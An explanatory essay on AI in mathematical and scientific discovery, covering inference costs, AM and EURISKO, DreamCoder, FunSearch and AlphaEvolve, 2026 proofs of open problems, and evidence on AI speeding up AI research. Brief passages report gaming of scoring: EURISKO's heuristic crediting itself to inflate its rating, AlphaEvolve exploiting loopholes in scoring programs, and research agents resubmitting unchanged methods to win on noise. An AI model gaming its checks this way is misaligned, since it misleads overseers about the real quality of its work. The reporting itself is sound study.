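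Sharpening also depends on what training rewards. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared training that only made a model's most probable answers more probable with training that rewarded correct answers. On maths problems, rewarding correct answers improved performance much more than the other method, which gave limited gains and could be unstable. The verifier therefore adds information that the model's own probabilities do not contain, even if the model could have produced every correct answer from the start.

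### The price of an attempt

The value of repeated sampling depends on what each attempt costs. Brown and colleagues spent $10.80 on five attempts per problem with a cheap DeepSeek model and solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite. One attempt per problem with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24%.

Prices have fallen quickly since then. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined test results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell about five- to tenfold a year, and they attribute a roughly threefold annual fall to better algorithms. The estimates are imprecise. For a set of difficult science questions, the 90% confidence interval runs from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold. For the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the interval is wide enough to include no fall at all.

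Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can happen at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Toby Ord expects the cost of inference to remain a burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his argument, which uses a chart OpenAI published for its o1 model. Using 100 times more computing to answer questions (inference) raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from 100 times more inference. He also thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models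 make good use of longer answers. A developer pays for training once, but longer answers cost more every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, agrees that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for problems a model can already solve. But it considers the 10,000-fold figure uncertain, because the chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axes, and training methods have probably improved since. It also doubts that high costs will last. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used five million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months, or fivefold a year. If costs instead fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may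 exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes Ord's view that costs are rising at the frontier, arguing that what matters is the cost of a model's attempt relative to what a person would charge for the same task. It found that this ratio had not risen from one leading model to the next. Even with spending limited to 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every three months. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that longer tasks naturally need more computing, just as a person charges more for a week's work than for a day's.

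Epoch AI's answer is more reassuring for routine work than for discovery, because someone who wants a result that no model has produced before has to pay the frontier price or wait for it to fall. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) also distinguishes inference for customers from inference that a laboratory uses to train its next model. In the second case, the laboratory pays for an expensive search once, and later users may benefit from what the model learned.

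Cheaper attempts help a reliable model much more than an unreliable one. If the price per attempt falls tenfold, the same budget buys ten times as many attempts. This extends the longest problem a model can solve by four or five steps for the model that gets 60% of its steps right, and by about 45 steps for the model that gets 95% right, if longer attempts cost no more than shorter ones.

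## Programs that search for algorithms, concepts and proofs

A language model that samples many answers works on a problem that somebody has given it. In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a program called AM that searched for interesting mathematical concepts without being given a problem to solve. Most later programs have gone back to working on given problems, and by 2026 they had solved some that had been open for decades.

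### AM and EURISKO

AM started with about 115 simple concepts, such as set, list and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept was a record with slots for details such as its definition, examples and generalisations. The heuristics proposed tasks, such as finding examples of one concept or generalising another, and scored them for interest. AM kept these tasks in a list and always did the one with the highest score. It could not prove anything, so it tested its conjectures only on examples.

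One of AM's heuristics was to loosen any definition that was rarely satisfied. List equality was one such definition, since two lists picked at random are rarely equal. In Lisp, the programming language Lenat used, two lists are equal if their first elements are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. Without the condition on first elements, any two lists of the same length satisfy the definition, and this gave AM a notion of number. It went on to addition, multiplication and divisors. Another heuristic was to look at extreme cases, and AM reached the primes by looking at numbers with very few divisors. It also produced Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

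After that AM found little of interest. Lenat and John Seely Brown offered an explanation in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). Lisp grew out of mathematical logic, so a short Lisp definition often has a mathematical meaning, and often still has one after a small change. AM could therefore find good concepts by changing definitions almost at random. As it moved into number theory, its definitions got longer, and random changes to a long definition usually produced nonsense. Its heuristics, which Lenat had written for sets and lists, also worked poorly for numbers. Because a smaller share of candidates was worth keeping, a faster computer would have produced only a few more good ones.

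Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could change its heuristics as well as its concepts. He had first tried altering AM's heuristics directly, but each was a long piece of Lisp and almost any change broke it. EURISKO divided a heuristic into many small slots, so changing one slot often produced another sensible rule. Its best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, where players design a fleet of spaceships within a budget. EURISKO tested its designs in simulated battles and arrived at a fleet of many small, slow, heavily armed ships, which won the American championship in 1981. Lenat checked the results each morning and removed mistakes, and he claimed about 60% of the credit for himself.

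EURISKO had no test for heuristics comparable to checking who won a simulated battle. It raised a heuristic's rating whenever the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. One new heuristic soon reached almost the highest possible rating, but Lenat found that it was only adding its own name to the list of contributors to other discoveries.

Number and prime were explicit concepts by Asvin G.'s definition, though they were new only to AM. It is less clear how much credit AM deserves, because Lenat chose the heuristics and recognised which results mattered. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna also found in 1984 that the published accounts did not fully explain how AM had reached its most famous results.

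### DreamCoder's library

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, learns to write short programs that match given examples, such as lists before and after sorting. It repeats three stages. First it searches for a program that solves each task, with a neural network suggesting which operations to try. Then it finds pieces of code that several solutions share and adds the most useful to its library as new operations. Finally it trains the network on its past solutions and on random programs built from the enlarged library.

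A shared piece earns its place if it makes everything shorter in total. DreamCoder looks for the library that minimises

length of the library + Σ length of each solution written with that library.

In one run it built a routine for picking out some elements of a list, used that to build a routine for finding the largest number, and used that to build one for finding the *n*th largest. It could then sort a list in one more short step, by listing the largest number, the second largest and so on. The same sorting program has 32 function calls when written in the original operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding it by brute-force search would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years.

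New routines can also slow the search, because they add options at every step. Suppose a language has 20 operations and a program needs 12 of them in a row, which makes about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> candidates. If ten new routines shorten the program to four steps, there are only 30<sup>4</sup>, or 810,000, candidates. But the search for a 12-step program that uses none of the new routines takes about 130 times as long. DreamCoder's network reduces this slowdown by learning which routines suit which tasks. DreamCoder therefore needs both explicit concepts (the routines) and implicit ones (what the network has learned about when to use them).

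Asvin G. names three ways machines might learn to create explicit concepts, and describes all three as research programmes rather than working methods. The first is to notice similar structures that recur in different proofs and turn them into a definition. DreamCoder already did this for small programs. Starting from a few operations in the original 1959 Lisp, it solved all 20 problems in a set of list problems after about five days on 64 processors, and reinvented some standard routines of modern programming in the process.

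However, DreamCoder can only extract routines from solutions it has already found. If every task is too hard for it, it has no solutions to compare, so people have to include some easier tasks. Its library also stays fixed while it works on a task, because it adds routines only between rounds of solving.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind program, replaced the search through small pieces of code with a language model that writes whole functions. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which can be explained with the card game Set. The game has 81 cards with four features, each of which can take three values. Players look for three cards that, on each feature, are either all alike or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no such triple. With four features, the largest cap set has 20 cards. With eight features, there are 6,561 cards,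 and nobody knows how large a cap set can be.

The researchers wrote a program that adds cards one at a time in order of priority and skips any card that would complete a triple. The language model writes the function that assigns the priorities. At each step, FunSearch shows the model a few of the best functions so far and prompts it for a better one. An evaluator runs the new function, discards it if it crashes, and otherwise scores it by the size of the resulting cap set. To avoid getting stuck at a local maximum, FunSearch keeps several separate populations of functions and periodically replaces the worst half of them with functions from the others.

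After trying about a million functions per run, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 cards with eight features, where the previous record was 496. Searching for functions was important because a short function has to use a pattern, which a list of 512 cards doesn't show. In related work, the mathematicians on the team read one of the functions and noticed that it treated certain groups of features alike. They turned this symmetry into an explicit concept and restricted the search to solutions that had it, which led to a better bound on how fast cap sets can grow.

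AlphaEvolve (2025) uses the same loop with stronger models and can edit an entire program instead of one function. It usually needs thousands of attempts rather than millions. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. This 2% saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They say it mainly suits problems where the goal is to build an object with a good numerical property, and that setting up a problem took a few hours on average. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known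 constructions and improved several. The improvements included new bounds for the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction.

Terence Tao described the failures on his blog. AlphaEvolve found no counterexamples to several famous conjectures, as one would expect if they are true. It did worse on problems in analytic number theory, even with expert hints. When the scoring program had a loophole, such as an inexact approximation, AlphaEvolve was good at finding it. EURISKO's heuristic had exploited Lenat's ratings in the same way. A fast search also finds flaws in its scoring program quickly, so the researchers had to write scoring programs without loopholes.

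According to the study, AlphaEvolve also often develops different search heuristics for different stages of a problem, which AM could not do. But most of AlphaEvolve's results are better constructions that use existing concepts.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

Reports of AI solving open problems were unreliable at first. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that OpenAI staff announced GPT-5 had solved ten problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, had missed. By May 2026 a model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. But companies seldom said how many other problems they had tried.

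*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on a list of problems fixed in advance. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems on his site that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. It gets one attempt, without human help or internet access, and has to stop after $300 or 72 hours. Using Lean makes the verdict almost certain, but it also makes the task harder, because a model may have a correct argument and fail to write it out in Lean. The disproof of the distance conjecture, for example, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

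GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra's run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various set-ups, and it solved three more. All attempts together cost over $220,000.

| Problem | Question | Astra's answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
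|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all the subsets of *n* whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>? | No | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if removing very few connections from any finite part makes two enough? | Not if "very few" is strict enough | 6 of 6 | $47–$271 |
| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from *n* numbers always involve far more than log *n* primes? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154–$249 |
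| 548 | Does a network with enough connections contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Is every fraction from 1 up to 2 the growth exponent for some forbidden pattern? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other models solved none. That difference alone would be weak evidence that Astra is better, but Astra solved both problems, 74 and 126, in all ten of its attempts, always for less than $300.

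Astra made 172 further attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems, and all failed. If each attempt had had a 2% chance of success, three or four would probably have succeeded, so the average chance was very low. The evidence about any particular problem is much weaker. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 only once each in three attempts, and a problem with a one-in-three chance of success per attempt would remain unsolved after three attempts 30% of the time. Astra may therefore have been capable of solving some of the unsolved problems.

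Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved soon afterwards, by 29 October. Many of the solutions were in OpenAI's large release of papers that month.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for the solution to each. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the answer is yes. In the solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches, getting thinner and faster. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as the official problem statement allows.

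About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, using a huge amount of computation. The agents, copies of an unreleased model that could run code and message each other, wrote about 130 billion tokens. At the speaking rate in Griffiths's comparison, a person would need more than 1,600 years to say as much. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

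OpenAI's staff directed much of the work. They gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents, with some trying to prove that the flow stays smooth and others looking for a breakdown. They also set some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these, a similar question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution as a starting point. Later they collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the rest, including the group that eventually succeeded.

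GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean proof made mathematicians confident in the result. In October, however, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably correct, but the paper may explain a different proof from the one in the code.

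The origin of the ideas is also disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same problem. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that they accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor the agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

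On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts took as much computing as successful ones, each group of results took about 32 such hours in total, which is still very little for a research paper. OpenAI told journalists that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model.

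Checking the papers has been much slower than writing them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that within a day OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half of the results were published without full verification. Information Age describes a senior mathematician who found the solution to one of his favourite problems in the collection, could not understand it, and said that as an editor he would have put it straight in the bin. Human reading is now the slow step for results without a Lean proof, so a faster model would only increase the number waiting to be checked.

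### Do the programs create concepts?

Before most of these results, Asvin G. argued that the AI systems of the time kept their concepts fixed while working on a problem. He thought this was true of language models during a chain of reasoning, AlphaGo during a game, and AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, which works within the fixed framework of Lean. In his view, these systems could not yet create a concept in order to solve the problem at hand, as Euler had done.

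A language model can define a new term, write it down and use it later, even though its connection strengths do not change while it answers. AlphaGo cannot do anything similar with its moves. Lean also accepts new definitions. Its rules are fixed, but fixed rules do not rule out new concepts, since Euler's concept of the degree of a point in a network can be defined within the fixed rules of ordinary set theory. The only way to find out whether the programs formed new concepts is to look at what they wrote.

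Astra's proof for problem 548 is short enough to follow. A tree is a connected network without loops. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that, for any *k* up to *n*, a network with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 connections contains every tree with *k* points. For trees with four points, more than *n* connections should be enough. Three separate triangles have nine points and nine connections but contain no tree with four points, so the limit cannot be lower.

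The natural approach is to fit the tree into the network piece by piece. As Adamczewski and Bloom describe it, Astra's proof counts something else. Take any ordering of the points, *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *v*<sub>*n*</sub>, together with a position *j* such that *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>*j*</sub> are connected. If the network has *m* connections, there are exactly 2*m*(*n* − 1)! such pairs, because either end of a connection can come first and the other points can follow in any order. Now choose a tree *T* with *k* points, and let *C*(*T*) be the number of pairs in which the first *j* points contain a copy of *T* that starts at *v*<sub>1</sub>. An argument by induction shows that

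2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ *C*(*T*) + (*k* − 2)*n*!.

If the network contains no copy of the tree, *C*(*T*) is zero, and dividing by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. So a network with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 connections must contain the tree.

This looks a lot like colouring the chessboard. The question doesn't mention the quantity *C*(*T*), and once the solver has it, they can count instead of searching for a way to fit the tree. Asvin G. treats the chessboard colouring as a new concept, even though looking for a quantity that stays the same was already an old technique. Counting the same things in two ways and considering all orderings are old techniques too, so by the same standard Astra created a new concept during a single attempt, unless the idea was already in the literature. On this evidence, Asvin G.'s claim was too strong.

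He also says that a good concept should carry a lot of information in one step, as the count above does, help with many problems, break a hard problem into parts that people can check separately, raise new questions and reveal connections between fields. Euler's networks did all of this, but it took centuries. Nobody can yet say the same of Astra's count, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts need time to tell an important new idea from a rearrangement of old ones. They give no verdict on the proof of problem 571, which Bloom considers the hardest of the five, and say it will take a while to work out how it relates to earlier work.

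Opinions of other results vary. In eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, one mathematician credited the model that disproved the distance conjecture with "ingenious ideas". The physicist and mathematician Edward Witten was less impressed by the novelty of a proof that OpenAI claimed in October. It concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and aims to show that the theory has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean code proved the right statement, though they did not claim to understand the 1,147-page argument fully. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten Balabans would have finished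 it by the 1990s. If he is right, the machine supplied the labour of several very good mathematicians, but the main concepts already existed.

A proof can also be correct without giving anyone a concept. Asvin G. asked readers to imagine a 10,000-page Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, that offered no insight into why it is true. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced something close to this. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that he chose the approach, that Claude supplied key steps, and that he did not yet fully understand the resulting Lean code. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% sure that the proof was correct. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists had certified it, but the first article says that nobody outside the team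 had yet reported checking that the code states the hypothesis correctly. Mathematicians had hoped that a proof would bring ideas they could use elsewhere, but any such ideas have yet to be extracted from the code. Alpöge expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route.

In nearly all these cases, people also chose the question. AM chose its own, which is one reason it remains interesting despite its modest results. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds that discovering the right lemma is often much harder than proving it. A model has to find lemmas to solve a long problem, so the recent proofs show some of this skill, but only toward a goal someone else had set.

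The second half of the Yang–Mills problem, proving that the theory predicts no massless particles, may be a better test of whether machines can create major concepts. The new work does not help with this half. Witten knows of nothing like Balaban's methods that a machine could extend to solve it, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

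## Research records: faster work and the rate of discovery

AI systems wrote hundreds of mathematical papers in 2026, but we can't tell from a count of results in one field whether discovery in general has become faster. Economists study that question by comparing how fast a technology improves with how many people work on it. Over the decades they examined, researchers had better computers every year, yet the fields studied needed more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate.

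### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. In other words,

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If crop yields keep rising by 2% a year while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity has halved. Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing spending on research by the wages of highly skilled workers.

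Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity is falling by about 6.8% a year, which halves it every ten years. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. These figures do not measure how much better computers helped, because chip design might have needed even more researchers without them.

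The main criticism is that the measure uses exponential growth as its baseline. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, a factor of 32 million. The next doubling therefore adds 32 million times as much density as the first did. If it takes 18 times as many researchers, then research productivity, measured as density added per researcher, has risen by a factor of nearly two million.

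Both calculations are correct, but the growth rate is the better measure because the question is whether progress is speeding up. Even by that measure, the record leaves room for machines to speed it up. Research effort rose 18-fold while density rose 32-million-fold, which makes *β* only about a sixth of *λ* in Jones's equation. Growth could therefore compound if the research workforce grew as fast as the technology improved. Copies of a program might multiply that fast if factories and experiments did not hold them back.

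Later estimates for software and AI algorithms also show that progress slows when research effort stays constant, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). AI research has avoided a slowdown by expanding very quickly. By one estimate cited in the paper, the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by two-thirds every year. But the staff of leading AI companies has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. So fast progress in AI is not, on its own, evidence that AI is speeding up research.

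### Faster work at AI companies

Most of the evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from companies that sell AI. The table gives only figures that companies report about themselves. The first three come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the fourth from Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, and the last from an OpenAI announcement that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

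| Company and measure | Starting point | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: how much Claude speeds up a small training program | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) |
| Anthropic: code added per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) |
| Anthropic: output per researcher, as staff estimate it | output without AI | 4 times as much (March 2026) |
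| Anthropic: share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI: share of research computing spent on running AI coding tools | level six months earlier | 100 times as much (July 2026) |

In the first test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. The test compares models fairly because they all start from the same code. But Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and should not be read as a real-world gain in training speed.

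Anthropic also says that the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 research staff, and Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. Developers can misjudge how much AI helps them. An influential 2025 study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

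The fourth figure comes from a scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On this scale, Claude "leads" a piece of work when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Business Today reports that Claude has not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measures, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge work done by AI.

None of this has yet amounted to a dramatic acceleration by Anthropic's own standard. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that the model "is not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its overall pace due to AI.

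The gain on one task can be 52-fold even if the overall gain is less than twofold. Engineers have already worked hard on the code that trains large models, so it has less room for improvement. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that code using 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Staff work is also only one of the inputs to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. Suppose, based on that share, that a 1% gain in staff output raises total research effort by a third of 1% when the computing available for experiments stays the same. A fourfold gain in staff output would then raise total effort by a factor of 4<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 1.6, and an eightfold gain would double it.

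Speeding up one step can also leave more work waiting at a slower one, as in Amdahl's law. Anthropic says its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and its staff have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but the company might never have assigned anyone to the job.

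Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap between activity and results in software development. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases by only 30%. Amdahl's formula would give a 30% rise in releases if coding made up 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changed. Programmers may also have written more code that they never meant to release.

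A measure of what the models can do might show an acceleration more directly. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the score of its best model rose by 15.5 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 points a year afterwards, an estimated 1.9-fold acceleration. If the second period starts with Opus 4.6 instead, the later rate is 67.4 points a year and the estimated acceleration is 4.3-fold.

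Both estimates rely heavily on one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which came out two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about eight points higher. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that came out after Mythos Preview, scored within about a point of the older trend. One jump cannot show that research has become faster, because a company can also get a better model by spending more on training.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received a confidential document from Anthropic for its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. The document included some results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research.

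### Research without a fixed score

Someone trying to make a program run faster has a clear measure of success after every change, but much research has no such measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike the data it was built on.

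Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software fault for them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

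The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and abandoned promising ones too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no solution of this kind existed, although it had about 110 hours left. Because the agents tried their most ambitious ideas first and rejected them based on unreliable tests, they were left with the least interesting ones.

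Other AI systems also reviewed the agents' work and raised many of the criticisms that the human graders later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. But the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and also made no new contribution.

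Two papers are too few to estimate how often such agents succeed. An agent that succeeded half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the grades were very low and the agents' own reviewers were also very critical. But the team could not test Anthropic's strongest models, and newer models may do better.

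In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also used Claude Opus 4.8, and their agents did much better. The task was to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or telling them what they want to hear. Each method could train a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results.

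Several benchmarks measured each behaviour. On a single benchmark, a method's score was

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before),

which is 1 for a perfect result and 0 for no improvement. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero overall. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

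For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost around $130 over that time, not counting the graphics processors. The researchers received $150 an hour.

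Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. It was hard to score well on a first attempt, and for three of the seven behaviours no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores differ only by measurement error, the best score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true level. People proposed about four ideas per behaviour, and the best of four would on average score only one standard deviation above it.

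For every behaviour, the agents' top method also improved the models on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so measurement error cannot explain everything. This is not independent evidence about Claude, though, because two of the three researchers have ties to Anthropic.

The agents did not need people to suggest a starting point. Chen and colleagues started 30 further runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. But people had already chosen the problems and built the scoring system. They also had to watch for cheating, which they detected in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents, for example, resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score.

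Since both studies used the same model, the difference in results probably comes mostly from the tasks. Chen and colleagues' agents got a reliable score after half an hour of training and could try again many times. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves whether an idea had failed or their experiment had been too weak to test it.

Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the researcher's choice would usually be rated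 higher.

People disagree about how much such judgement matters to AI progress. Anthropic argues that new ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making systems larger and fixing what breaks. If so, agents like those of Chen and colleagues could speed up most of the work. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much the development of leading AI systems depends on open-ended research.

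### Whether the gains sustain themselves

Faster research might still compound if each better model speeds up work on the next one enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether this is happening. In their basic model, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing if

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1.

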